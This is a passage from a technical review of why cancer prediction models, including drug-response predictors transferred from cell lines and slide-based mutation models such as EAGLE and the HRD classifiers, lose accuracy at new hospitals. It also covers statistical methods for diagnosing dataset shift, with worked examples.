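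This procedure assumes that a shared pattern predicts response in the same way in cell lines and patients. If a pattern makes cells sensitive in a dish but the outcome in the patient depends on the immune system, aligning the profiles will not help, because alignment addresses a change in P(x) but not a change in P(y | x).

Peres da Silva, Suphavilai and Nagarajan (2021) compared several such methods, including their own deep method, TUGDA, on TCGA patients. They trained the models on GDSC cell lines and made predictions for 22 drugs. Patients with a complete or partial response counted as responders, and those with stable or progressing disease as non-responders. For each drug, the researchers tested whether the model predicted greater sensitivity for the responders.

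| Method | Drugs with a significant difference, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| TUGDA | 9 |
| TRANSACT | 7 |
| Deep-learning baseline | 7 |
| PRECISE, a forerunner of TRANSACT | 6 |
| Deep-learning baseline with ComBat batch correction | 4 |
| Elastic net with ComBat batch correction | 4 |
| Elastic net | 4 |

Chance would produce about one significant result among 22 drugs at the 5% level, so all these methods probably carried over some signal from cell lines. The benefit of alignment is less clear. TRANSACT reached significance for no more drugs than the deep-learning baseline, although it had the largest significant effect for five drugs and the baseline for only two. TUGDA's own developers reported its two-drug lead. Even TUGDA did not clearly separate responders from non-responders for 13 of the 22 drugs, and a significant difference between groups can be too small to guide treatment.

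Tang, Powell and Gottlieb (2022) report higher accuracy in *Molecular pathways enhance drug response prediction using transfer learning*. They converted gene measurements into scores for molecular pathways before transferring a model from cell lines, and report an AUC of 0.77 on tumours and a typical error of 0.11 on xenografts of triple-negative breast cancer. They favour pathways partly because a pathway score is easier to interpret than thousands of separate genes and can suggest why a drug works. More recently, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *A disentangled transformer-based transfer learning framework to predict patient drug response*, use profiles of individual tumour cells to predict how the patient will respond.

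A model can achieve a high AUC across many cancers just by recognising the cancer type, because response rates differ between cancers. *Training Strategy Optimization to Mitigate Shortcut Learning in Pan-Cancer Drug Response Prediction* (2026) re-examined methods that align cell lines with patients and found that their accuracy across all cancers could differ significantly from their accuracy within a cancer type. Accuracy within a type is the relevant measure because doctors nearly always know the cancer type already.

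### Adapting a model with a few labelled patients

If alignment alone is not enough, a hospital might supply some labelled patients of its own. Jimenez Cortes and colleagues tested how much pretraining helps in that case, using a model trained in three stages:

1. Two autoencoders learned to compress cell lines to 700 numbers and drugs to 50. This stage used the CTRP and GDSC data without any drug responses.
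2. The researchers added a small classifier and trained it together with the encoders on 28,833 labelled pairs of cell line and drug, to distinguish sensitive from resistant.
3. They adapted the model to TCGA with a small number of labelled patient–drug pairs. The drug encoder stayed fixed, because 32 drugs are too few to retrain it safely.

The comparison model had the same structure but skipped pretraining and learned entirely from the labelled cell lines. This isolates the effect of pretraining better than comparing two unrelated networks would.

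Pretraining gave no consistent benefit when the training and test datasets were similar. The two models did about equally well on held-out CTRP and GDSC pairs and on new cell lines, and both did much worse on new drugs. They were also comparable on CCLE, whose profiles were very close to the training data.

Both models did poorly on TCGA patients without adaptation. Both improved as they received more labelled pairs, and the pretrained model stayed ahead throughout. With about 20 labelled samples, its AUC was already substantially higher than the comparison model's. Hanczar and colleagues saw a similar pattern on the easier task of recognising cancer, where transfer from cell lines also helped most when there were few labelled patients.

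The paper argues that tests on cell lines undervalue pretraining, and that developers should judge a model by how few labelled patients it needs. That is a sensible criterion for a hospital that could label 20 patients but never 2,000. The result is a reason to try staged training, but it doesn't show that the adapted model would help patients. The model's AUC pools many drugs and cancers, so some of the improvement could come from learning which ones have high response rates. A baseline that uses only those rates would show how much, as would separate results for each drug within each cancer. A comparison with a penalised regression trained on the same 20 patients would also be useful.

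Such detailed results need more patients than TCGA has. Its 2,485 pairs give an average of 78 patients per drug, spread over many types of cancer. If half of those 78 responded and a model had an AUC of 0.65, the 95% interval, by the formula given earlier, would be about 0.53 to 0.77, which ranges from nearly useless to fairly good.

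## How models that predict mutations from tissue slides do at new hospitals

Labels are easier to collect for models that predict mutations from tissue slides, because many patients have both a slide and a DNA test. A large hospital can therefore pair thousands of images with known mutations. Sequencing takes weeks, and developers hope doctors can use a model trained on these pairs to identify within an hour which tumours probably carry a treatable alteration. At a new hospital, the stains and scanners differ as well as the patients.

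### From tiles to a genomic label

A whole slide is too large for a network to process at once, so developers cut it into tiles. Loeffler, El Nahhas and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction of homologous recombination deficiency from routine histology*, used a typical method to detect homologous recombination deficiency (HRD). Tumours with HRD cannot properly repair breaks through both strands of their DNA, which can make them vulnerable to drugs called PARP inhibitors. The method has five steps:

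1. They cut each slide into tiles 256 micrometres wide and adjusted the colours to a common standard.
2. A pretrained image network turned each tile into 2,048 numbers, its features. The network had learned first from ordinary photographs and then from about 32,000 slides without labels.
3. They drew 512 tiles at random for each patient.
4. A small attention network scored the tiles and averaged their features, giving more weight to tiles with high scores.
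5. A final layer converted the average into a probability of HRD.

If tile i has features hᵢ and attention score sᵢ, its weight aᵢ and the slide's average z are

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),  z = Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ.

If 12 of the 512 tiles show tumour and score 4, while the others score 0, those 12 tiles get 57% of the weight, compared with 2% in a plain average. The attention network learns its scores from a single label per patient, so nobody has to outline the tumour by hand. But it can also learn to give high scores to tiles with any other feature that correlates with the label, including one specific to a hospital.

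The label itself came from DNA. Loeffler and colleagues added up three kinds of chromosome damage and applied a widely used cut-off of 42.

### HRD models moved from TCGA to CPTAC

Researchers trained a separate model for each of nine cancers in TCGA. They then tested the finished models on CPTAC data for the four cancers with suitable data.

| Cancer | TCGA patients | AUC in TCGA (cross-validation) | CPTAC patients | AUC in CPTAC |
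|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endometrial | 467 | 0.79 | 99 | 0.93 |
| Pancreatic | 173 | 0.58 | 139 | 0.81 |
| Lung adenocarcinoma | 460 | 0.66 | 106 | 0.73 |
| Squamous lung | 451 | 0.55 | 108 | 0.57 |

All four AUCs were higher in the new cohort. This is odd because the CPTAC slides came from frozen tissue and the TCGA slides from formalin-fixed tissue, so the preparation differed as well as the cohort.

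Loeffler and colleagues suggest that the CPTAC cohorts' small size and greater class imbalance may explain the rise. Imbalance leaves few positive patients, which makes the AUC vary widely in both directions rather than pushing it upwards. If 8 of the 99 endometrial patients had HRD, for instance, a model with a true AUC of 0.79 would have a standard error of about 0.10, so a score of 0.93 would not be surprising. The published margins of error leave out this uncertainty because they describe only the spread between the five cross-validation models, all tested on the same CPTAC patients. The margin for squamous lung cancer was only ±0.01 because the five models had similar AUCs, but an estimate from 108 patients is less precise than that.

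The endometrial patients in CPTAC also seem to have been easier to classify. Loeffler and colleagues ran a model trained only on breast cancer on both endometrial cohorts, and its AUC was 0.70 in TCGA and 0.87 in CPTAC. Neither cohort was used to train it, so the gap must come from the patients and slides, either by chance or because the CPTAC cases were more clear-cut. The endometrial model's AUC rose by about the same amount, from 0.79 to 0.93. That rise is poor evidence that the model lost no accuracy on the new cohort, because easier cases could hide a drop.

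A new test set can also be easier because it lacks the hard classes. In *TAP-Path*, Hasan, Yeafi and Islam (2026) trained a model to recognise 32 cancer types from TCGA slides. It was 88.0% accurate on held-out TCGA images and 91.2% on 433 CPTAC slides, but the CPTAC slides covered only kidney and endometrial cancer. A fairer comparison would use the model's TCGA accuracy on those two cancers.

Loeffler and colleagues repeated the HRD work after replacing the image network with UNI, a newer pathology foundation model, and also changing the pooling network. The results did not clearly improve, and the original method still did better in two of the four CPTAC tests.

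### Predicting one alteration by recognising another

Some alterations are much easier to predict than others. Prediction of microsatellite instability is the best established. The review *Next-Generation Biomarkers and Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer* cites a meta-analysis of 30 studies with a pooled sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.86. According to the review, models also predict *BRAF* mutations well enough for clinical use, but not *KRAS*, *NRAS* or *PIK3CA* mutations.

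The *BRAF* result may be less reliable than it looks. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, by Dawood, Branson and colleagues, reports strong dependencies between biomarkers in the datasets used to train slide models, so a model cannot isolate the effect of any one of them. *BRAF* mutations often occur in tumours with microsatellite instability, and CLP Magazine reports that models often used this co-occurrence to predict the mutation. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers looked only at tumours with microsatellite instability, or only at high-grade breast cancers.

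In a hypothetical example of how this could affect predictions at a new hospital, a model detects microsatellite instability perfectly but has no other information about *BRAF*. At both hospitals, 200 of 1,000 tumours have the instability, and 5% of the other 800 have a *BRAF* mutation.

| | Source hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable tumours with a *BRAF* mutation | 100 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
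| Stable tumours with a *BRAF* mutation | 40 of 800 | 40 of 800 |
| AUC for *BRAF*, all tumours | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| AUC for *BRAF*, unstable tumours only | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The new hospital might see more patients with inherited instability, whose tumours rarely have the *BRAF* mutation. The AUC would then fall even if the slides from the two hospitals looked alike, so correcting for stain or scanner would not help. A developer can check for this problem using only the source hospital's data, by calculating the AUC separately in stable and unstable tumours.

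The HRD study shows a similar pattern in breast cancer. Basal-like tumours made up 45% of those with HRD and 7% of the rest, so a model could score well by recognising that subtype. The AUC was 0.78 overall but 0.62 among tumours negative for both the oestrogen receptor and HER2, a group that includes most basal-like tumours. But it was 0.80 among receptor-positive, HER2-negative tumours, so the model had learned more than the subtype.

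Hospitals may also use different tests to define the label. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, notes that laboratories can test for microsatellite instability by staining for repair proteins, amplifying DNA or sequencing, and that these tests sometimes disagree. A model trained on results from one test and judged against another will appear to make errors where the two tests differ. The review also cites TCGA-trained mutation classifiers that did worse on another hospital's cases.

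According to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning*, clinicians should not replace molecular testing with these models until evaluation standards improve.

### An *EGFR* model that largely kept its accuracy

The strongest evidence that a slide model can stay accurate at new hospitals comes from lung cancer. Doctors use mutations in the *EGFR* gene to decide whether a patient should start with a drug that targets EGFR. Campanella, Kumar and colleagues built EAGLE to predict these mutations (*Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model for lung cancer*, 2025). They fine-tuned Prov-GigaPath, an open foundation model, on 5,174 slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York.

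| Test data | Scanned slides | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Memorial Sloan Kettering, held out | 1,742 | 0.847 |
| Mount Sinai, New York, Philips scanner | 294 | 0.870 |
| Mount Sinai, Aperio scanner | 241 | 0.877 |
| Mount Sinai, Pramana scanner | 259 | 0.884 |
| TCGA | 519 | 0.860 |
| Technical University of Munich | 76 | 0.808 |
| Sahlgrenska University Hospital, Gothenburg | 95 | 0.772 |
| Memorial Sloan Kettering, silent trial | 197 | 0.890 |

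The paper's main external AUC is 0.870, measured on 1,484 slides. More than half of those are repeat scans of 294 slides from Mount Sinai, which is in the same city as the training hospital. The two European cohorts had the lowest AUCs, but both are small. If 15 of the 95 Gothenburg slides had a mutation, the 95% interval for the AUC would run from about 0.63 to 0.92, which is too wide to show whether accuracy fell there.

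The held-out AUC of 0.847 is also a low baseline for comparison, because it combines results from primary tumours and metastases. EAGLE had an AUC of 0.90 on primary lung tumours and 0.75 on metastases, which often supply less tissue and partly resemble the organ they have spread to. TCGA sought primary tumours, so EAGLE's AUC of 0.860 there should be compared with 0.90, which makes the loss about 0.04. Damaged slides caused part of that loss. Without the slides whose artefacts most obscured the tissue, the AUC in TCGA was 0.918.

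Campanella and colleagues then ran a silent trial, in which a model makes predictions on live cases but doctors do not act on them. From May to August 2024, EAGLE analysed new cases at Memorial Sloan Kettering as they arrived, and its AUC on 197 primary tumours was 0.890. The researchers finished the model before these slides existed, which rules out most kinds of leakage. But the slides came from the hospital that supplied the training data, so the trial did not test the model at a new hospital.

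The trial also tested a workflow that uses EAGLE, the model, to reduce rapid genetic testing. The hospital normally runs a rapid test on each lung adenocarcinoma, which uses up tissue that sequencing may need. Under the workflow, tumours with very low EAGLE scores count as negative, those with very high scores count as positive, and only the rest get the rapid test. Campanella and colleagues set three pairs of cut-offs using earlier patients. The most cautious pair would have avoided 18% of rapid tests in the trial, compared with 25% among the earlier patients. The least cautious pair would have avoided 43% in both groups.

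With the least cautious cut-offs, 96.3% of the tumours that the workflow called negative had no *EGFR* mutation (95% interval 93.0% to 99.2%), compared with 95.4% for the rapid test alone in earlier years. The 96.3% describes the model and the rapid test together, since 57% of the tumours still went through the rapid test. Pao, Biggs and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting EGFR mutational status from pathology images using a real-world dataset*, reported a model with a similar AUC of 0.870, but only 41% of its positive results were right in a cohort where 15% of tumours had the mutation. Campanella and colleagues require sequencing before a patient starts a targeted drug.

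EAGLE's result was ready in a median of 44 minutes, compared with about 49 hours for the rapid test and 18 days for sequencing. Some of its false positives had mutations in related genes such as *ERBB2*. Some samples that had an *EGFR* mutation but scored below 0.5 were mostly blood.

The cut-offs may transfer less well to a new scanner than the ranking does. When Campanella and colleagues scanned 224 Mount Sinai slides on all three machines, scores from the Philips scanner correlated at only 0.83 with those from either of the others, although the AUCs were nearly the same. The lower cut-offs were between 0.004 and 0.038, so a small change in score could affect whether a patient gets the rapid test. A hospital with another scanner would need to check the cut-offs on its own slides. The researchers have released the code and weights so that other laboratories can do this.

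### Hospital signatures in foundation models

The hospital signatures that Howard and colleagues found in TCGA slides persist in the features of newer models. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, took 2,000 tiles from TCGA, covering five cancers and five contributing centres, and ran them through ten foundation models. For every tile they found the 50 others with the most similar features, then calculated a robustness index over all tiles:

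R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre).

In this dataset, two random tiles are as likely to share a cancer type as a centre (21% each), so an index of 1 means that cancer type and centre count equally. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h scored 0.93 and Phikon-v2 0.74. The index probably overstates the weaker models' performance, because tiles from the same slide share both cancer type and centre, which moves the ratio closer to 1.

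A linear classifier given Phikon-v2's features identified the centre of 99.3% of tiles, but the cancer type of only 83%. A classifier for cancer type could still ignore the centre, so de Jong and colleagues also examined the errors of one that gives each tile the most common label among its nearest neighbours. If the centre did not matter, one in five of the neighbours responsible for wrong answers would come from the same centre as the misclassified tile. For Phikon-v2, the figure was above 95% among the closest neighbours. These neighbours cannot be from the same slide as the tile, because a slide has only one cancer type, so this is better evidence of the centre's influence than the index.

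The PathoROB benchmark extended these tests to 20 foundation models, with 28 tissue or cancer classes from 34 medical centres. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025; journal version June 2026) found robustness deficits in all 20. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that helped to develop the benchmark, the source hospital could be identified from the models' features with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal with high confidence because the tile came from a hospital it had associated with healthy tissue. Corrections applied after pretraining made such errors considerably rarer but did not eliminate them.

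On PathoROB's version of the index, which runs from 0 to 1, the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025). Models pretrained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69). The ranking also seems stable across datasets. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) applied a new measure to 20 models on three benchmarks, and the rankings on different datasets had correlations of about 0.90. A developer can therefore use a published ranking to narrow the choice of model. Aignostics, a company that helped develop PathoROB, also uses the benchmark to promote its own foundation model, Atlas 2.

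Developers can also raise these scores without training a new model from scratch. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), further training raised every tested model's average PathoROB index by between 0.048 and 0.366, and most ended near 0.9. The features became worse at separating the tissue classes, but this loss was comparatively small.

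EAGLE may have performed fairly well at new hospitals partly because all its training slides came from one hospital, so it could not have learned to use differences between hospitals to predict *EGFR* mutations.

### Camelyon17 then and now

The most quoted figures for slides at new hospitals are from Camelyon17, on which the accuracy of standard models fell from 93.2% to 70.3%. These models were detecting breast cancer in small patches of lymph node, not predicting mutations. Detection is a much easier problem because pathologists can see on the slide whether cancer is present.

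The drop of 23 points overstates the effect of changing hospital. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that the training and internal test patches came from the same 30 slides at three hospitals. The external test patches came from only 10 slides at one other hospital, so a few unusual slides could change the result substantially.

Accuracy also varies between new hospitals. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) retrained the standard network from scratch. The network was 96.6% accurate on the internal test, 78.7% accurate at one unseen hospital and 67.3% accurate at another. Models without pathology pretraining therefore still lose accuracy at new hospitals.

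Foundation models score much higher. *THUNDER* (2025) fitted linear classifiers to the features of several pathology models and obtained F1-scores, which combine precision and sensitivity, of 98% to 99% on its version of the task. These scores can show that the gap between hospitals has closed only if the test patches came from new hospitals. If they came from the training hospitals, the scores should be compared with 93.2%, not 70.3%.

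In *PRISM*, a benchmark unrelated to the drug screen of that name, Koyun (2026) tested how well classifiers built on eight foundation models transfer between hospitals. For each model, Koyun trained a simple classifier on patches from each of the five Camelyon17 hospitals in turn and tested it on the other four, giving 20 pairs of hospitals. More labels from the source hospital generally improved calibration at the new one. When Koyun moved classifiers between different tasks, extra labels could make calibration worse, most clearly from colon polyps to lymph nodes. Extra source labels made calibration worse in 86% to 88% of cases when the AUC on the target data was below about 0.85, but in only 1% to 8% when it was above. More labels probably make a classifier more confident, which helps only if it still ranks the new patches well.

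Controlled experiments on stains and scanners are also encouraging. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a 2026 study of soft-tissue tumours, tested seven models on slides with varied staining and scanning. UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN were the most robust, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. These experiments don't cover differences between hospitals' patients, such as in how *BRAF* mutations and microsatellite instability are linked, and better image features cannot correct for those differences.

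## Finding out why accuracy fell

When a model loses accuracy at a new hospital, the cause may be the scanner, the patients or the way the laboratory defines a positive result. The remedies differ, and correcting the stain will not help if the new hospital simply sees more metastases. A tester can narrow down the cause in four steps:

1. Rule out processing errors, sampling error and a published figure that was too high from the start.
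2. List the known differences between the two cohorts, such as assay, tissue preservation, tumour purity, stage, subtype, ancestry, treatment, prevalence and the definition of the label.
3. Compare the unlabelled target data with the source data, including the model's outputs on each.
4. Use target labels to separate the effect of a different mix of patients from worse predictions for similar patients.

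### Errors that are not dataset shift

The tester should look for processing errors first because they are easy to fix. A pipeline may take logarithms twice, match genes by outdated names or fill in missing genes with zeros. The tester should count how many of the model's genes are missing from the new data, and compare the typical reading of each remaining gene in the two cohorts. In cancers that affect both sexes, the gene *XIST* helps to reveal swapped samples because it is normally active only in female cells. If its reading often contradicts the recorded sex, someone has probably mixed up the files. An AUC well below 0.5 suggests that the labels are reversed, and swapping them back would raise an AUC of 0.25 to 0.75.

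Sampling error can look like a loss of accuracy. Suppose a model had an AUC of 0.85 on 100 source patients and 0.78 on 100 target patients, with 30 positive cases in each group. The formula given earlier yields standard errors of 0.047 and 0.055, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.047² + 0.055²) = 0.072. The 95% interval for the loss runs from −0.07 to 0.21, which includes zero, so the drop may be due to sampling error alone.

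The AUC on the source data may also have been inflated by leakage or by hospitals that supplied both training and test patients. The tester can repeat the source test with each hospital's patients in either the training set or the test set, but not both. If the source AUC then falls from 0.85 to 0.80, and the AUC on the new cohort is 0.78, only 0.02 of the loss is left to explain.

### Changes in the assay and the tissue

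The PAM50 breast cancer classifier compares a tumour's 50 gene readings with the typical profile of each subtype. A platform that reads some of those genes too high distorts the comparison. PAM50's developers used one manufacturer's microarray, and *CrossLink* warns that accuracy falls significantly on data from other platforms.

Hospitals usually preserve tumours in formalin and paraffin, whereas TCGA sought frozen ones. Formalin breaks RNA into fragments. *Whole Transcriptome Profiling of Adrenocortical Tumors Using Formalin-Fixed Paraffin-Embedded Samples* compared nine fixed and nine frozen adrenal tumour samples. On a scale where 10 means intact RNA, the fixed samples averaged 2.2 and the frozen ones 7.9. The fixed samples also gave fewer usable reads, 3.6 million against 5.1 million. But both kinds showed about 18,000 active genes, so counting detected genes alone would miss these differences.

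Fixation affects the readings of some genes more than others. In *Integrative multi-omics networks identify PKCδ and DNA-PK as master kinases*, researchers sequenced frozen and fixed samples of the same 45 glioblastomas and found 4,668 genes with consistent readings. They used such genes to build a separate classifier for fixed tissue. It assigned a subtype to 73% of 133 other fixed samples, with an error rate of about 15%.

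When the fixed samples come from one laboratory and the frozen ones from another, nobody can tell the effect of fixation from the effect of the laboratory. *The analysis of transcriptomic signature of TNBC* merged its own fixed breast tumours with frozen ones from TCGA, and the two groups formed separate clusters until batch correction. Fixation or any other difference between the laboratories may have caused the separation. A single cluster after correction also doesn't prove that a classifier will work on the fixed samples, because correction can align the averages without restoring the signal in damaged genes.

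Tumour purity is the share of a sample that consists of cancer cells. If that share is a, a gene's reading is roughly

reading = a × (level in cancer cells) + (1 − a) × (level in normal tissue).

*Systematic Bias in Genomic Classification Due to Contaminating Non-neoplastic Tissue* (Elloumi, Hu and colleagues, 2011) used this equation to mix the profiles of 55 breast tumours with those of normal tissue from the same patients. As the share of normal tissue rose, PAM50 classified tumours as less aggressive subtypes and as lower risk. The predictions of a 70-gene signature changed in both directions. It moved 9 tumours from good to poor prognosis and 11 from poor to good, and even classified 67% of the pure normal samples as poor prognosis. PAM50's errors were more predictable because its genes vary little between normal samples.

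When Elloumi and colleagues subtracted the contribution of normal cells in 24 other patients with carefully estimated tumour purity, the PAM50 risk category rose in 8 patients and fell in none. They regard their simulations as a plausible worst case, because normal cells may yield less RNA than cancer cells. A laboratory experiment in *PAM50 Breast Cancer Subtyping by RT-qPCR* gives some support to the direction of the simulated effect. Researchers diluted tumour RNA with RNA from normal breast tissue, and a luminal B sample was reclassified as luminal A, a less aggressive subtype, once half the RNA was normal.

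Tumour purity is hard to correct for because it also varies with the disease. *Systematic pan-cancer analysis of tumour purity* compared it across 21 TCGA cancers and, within several of them, across subtypes and grades. Estimates from genomic data agreed well with one another but only weakly with those from stained tissue. A tester should therefore estimate purity by the same method in both cohorts before concluding that it differs.

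### Changes in patients, treatment and labels

A different mix of subtypes can cause errors through preprocessing alone, as when PAM50 users centre each gene on their own cohort's median. The median for *ESR1*, the oestrogen-receptor gene, was 1.68 in the training cohort and 3.34 in a Norwegian cohort of 48 receptor-positive tumours, so after centring, the same reading would be 1.66 lower in the Norwegian cohort. *Molecular subtyping for clinically defined breast cancer subgroups* reports that standard centring misclassified 25 of 75 tumours in a subset of the training cohort that was only 15% receptor-positive. In a subset made up entirely of basal-like tumours, it misclassified 45 of 57.

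A narrower range of risk among patients lowers the AUC even when the predicted risks remain accurate. Suppose a model accurately gives 100 source patients a 10% risk of relapse and another 100 a 50% risk. Its AUC is 0.74. If both risks are still accurate at a cancer centre but 90% of its patients belong to the high-risk group, the AUC there is 0.57, because fewer pairs of patients have different predicted risks. The tester should compare the spread of predicted risks in the two cohorts before concluding that the model is at fault.

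New treatments change the prognosis associated with a given tumour profile. Breast cancers with extra copies of the *HER2* gene had a poor outlook before trastuzumab, a drug that targets the HER2 protein. A model trained on patients from that period would overestimate the risk for many such patients today, even if their tumours' readings were identical. Treatment records and dates of diagnosis are the best evidence of this problem, since the change doesn't appear in the tumour data.

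A change in prevalence, the share of patients with the condition, alters what a positive result means, as in the earlier example of label shift. If π is the prevalence, the positive predictive value (the share of positive results that are right) is

PPV = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)].

With sensitivity and specificity both 90%, this gives:

| Per 1,000 patients | Prevalence 50% | Prevalence 10% |
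|---|---|---|
| True positives | 450 | 90 |
| False positives | 50 | 90 |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 50% |
| Negative predictive value | 90% | 99% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

Overall accuracy is the same in both columns, so a complaint about false alarms is weak evidence that the model has got worse. In practice, sensitivity and specificity can also change, for example when a hospital with fewer cases also sees milder ones.

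The same label may also mean different things in two cohorts. In *VGL-stGen*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how much the definition of "tumour" matters in small patches of lung tissue. They fitted a simple classifier to the features from each of 14 pretrained image networks and evaluated the classifiers on 452 TCGA slides. One definition counted only patches labelled as tumour, while the other also counted patches labelled as dead tissue or as mixed. Switching definitions changed balanced accuracy by a median of 0.119 across the networks, and by 0.044 for a classifier that used only colour.

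The slides and the networks' features were the same under both definitions, so a new hospital or scanner cannot explain the difference. But the share of positive patches changed with the definition, and the researchers refitted each classifier, so the 0.119 difference is not the effect of relabelling alone. They also chose the definition during development and call the analysis exploratory. The analysis gives no reason to prefer either definition for clinical use. It does give a reason to read both labelling protocols before comparing scores and, if possible, to relabel some target patients by the source's rules.

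### Tests that need no target labels

The tester can train a **domain classifier** on patients from both cohorts to tell source samples from target samples, then measure its AUC on held-out patients. An AUC near 0.5 means that this classifier could not distinguish the cohorts. A high AUC shows that the cohorts differ, and the genes with the most weight suggest how. For example, if those genes are known to degrade in formalin, fixation is a likely cause of the difference.

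Data on thousands of genes can distinguish almost any two laboratories, but most of the differences may not affect the model under test. Comparing the model's outputs in the two cohorts as well is more informative. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several ways of detecting shift in a range of datasets. Statistical tests on the outputs of a pretrained classifier did best, while domain classifiers helped to describe the shift and judge whether it was harmful.

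**Maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD) compares two cohorts without training a classifier. It needs a measure of similarity between patients, commonly

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical profiles and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls. Then

MMD² = average k within the source + average k within the target − 2 × average k between them.

If the averages are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.50, MMD² is 0.18. To see whether chance could produce that value, the tester repeatedly shuffles the patients between the cohorts and recalculates MMD² each time. A significant result shows that the distributions differ, but not which genes are responsible or whether accuracy fell. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) reports that MMD detected shifts less accurately than domain classifiers and output tests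 did, and that the sensitivity of the latter two methods depended on the number of test samples. A non-significant result from 30 patients is therefore weak evidence that the distributions match.

**Label-shift estimation** uses the model's known errors to work out the prevalence in the target. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, start from the confusion matrix C, which gives the share of source patients with each combination of predicted and true class. If μ is the share of target patients predicted to be in each class, then

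w = C⁻¹μ,

where w is the ratio of each class's frequency in the target to its frequency in the source.

Take the classifier with 90% sensitivity and specificity, developed where half the patients were positive. If it flags 18% of the target patients, the equations are

0.45w₁ + 0.05w₀ = 0.18 and 0.05w₁ + 0.45w₀ = 0.82.

The solution is w₁ = 0.2 and w₀ = 1.8, so the estimated prevalence is 0.2 × 50% = 10%. An inaccurate classifier can still be used, but it makes the estimate less precise. With 200 target patients, the standard error is about 3 percentage points in this example and would be about 17 if sensitivity and specificity were both 60%. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes alternatives that use the model's predicted probabilities instead of its yes-or-no classifications. One of them estimates the ratios by maximum likelihood and assumes those probabilities are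 correct.

The prevalence formula assumes that tumours of a given class look the same in both cohorts. Suppose the prevalence is still 50%, but a batch effect has cut sensitivity to 34% and raised specificity to 98%. The classifier again flags 18% of patients, and the formula again gives a prevalence of 10%. A tester who trusted this estimate would conclude that positive cases had become rare, when the model was missing about two-thirds of them.

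**Importance weighting** estimates accuracy on the target from labelled source patients. Each of them gets the weight

w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x),

so that those who resemble the target patients count for more. A domain classifier can supply this ratio. If it gives a patient the probability c of coming from the target, the weight is c / (1 − c), multiplied by the number of source patients and divided by the number of target patients. The weighted accuracy is a forecast of accuracy on the target, provided that P(y | x) has not changed and that the source contains patients of every kind in the target. When the domain classifier separates the cohorts almost perfectly, a handful of patients get nearly all the weight and the forecast is useless. Weighting by a few clinical variables is usually more practical than weighting by 20,000 genes.

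A test that doesn't use outcomes cannot detect a pure concept shift. Two target hospitals could have patients with exactly the same profiles, yet 20% of the patients with a certain profile might relapse at one and 60% at the other. Without outcomes, the two datasets are identical, so any calculation gives the same answer for both. Lipton and colleagues point out that detecting and correcting a shift without target labels is impossible unless one assumes something about how the data changed. A tester who suspects a change in treatment therefore has to collect outcomes.

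### Splitting the loss

Suppose a model is 95% accurate on subtype A and 70% accurate on subtype B. In the source, 80% of patients have subtype A, so its overall accuracy is

0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 70% = 90%.

In the target only 40% have subtype A. If accuracy within each subtype stayed the same, the overall figure would be

0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 70% = 80%.

This is importance weighting with a single variable. Each source patient with subtype A gets a weight of 0.5, and each with subtype B gets a weight of 3. With these weights, 1,000 source patients are about as informative as 500 unweighted ones.

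The tester then obtains labels and finds that the accuracy is 74%. The change in case mix explains 10 of the 16 points lost, leaving 6 unexplained. With 200 target patients, the 95% interval around 74% is about 68% to 80%, so chance could account for most of those 6 points. If a larger sample confirms them, the tester can calculate accuracy within each subtype. Suppose it is still 95% for A but has fallen to 60% for B. The tester can then look for something that affects subtype B, such as low purity or a different test for the label. The remaining loss is not necessarily concept shift, because the patients within a subtype may differ in ways the calculation ignored.

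The split also depends on the order of the calculation. A 10-point fall in accuracy on subtype B lowers overall accuracy by 6 points if 60% of patients have that subtype, but by 2 points if 20% do.

| Mix of A and B used to measure the worse predictions | Loss due to case mix | Loss due to worse predictions |
|---|---|---|
| The target's, 40:60 | 10 points | 6 points |
| The source's, 80:20 | 14 points | 2 points |
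| A shared mix, 64:36 | 12.4 points | 3.6 points |

Economists have long used the first two calculations, known as Oaxaca–Blinder decompositions, to study differences between groups. The third follows Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. They compare predictions on the kinds of patients that are common in both cohorts:

1. Train a domain classifier. With equal numbers from each cohort, give every source patient the weight c and every target patient the weight 1 − c. The two weighted groups then have the same mix.
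2. Compare the model's error on the source with its error on the weighted source patients. The difference comes from a larger share of patients who were already hard to classify.
3. Compare the error on the weighted source patients with that on the weighted target patients. The difference comes from a change in the relation between inputs and labels.
4. Compare the error on the weighted target patients with that on the whole target. The difference comes from patients who are rare or absent in the source.

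In the example, these steps account for 4.0, 3.6 and 8.4 points. Each suggests a different response. The 8.4 points, for instance, are a reason to collect data from more patients with subtype B. Cai and colleagues demonstrated the method on employment records and satellite images, which have far more labels than most cancer cohorts. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) points out that many such methods give no confidence intervals, which matter most when labels are few.

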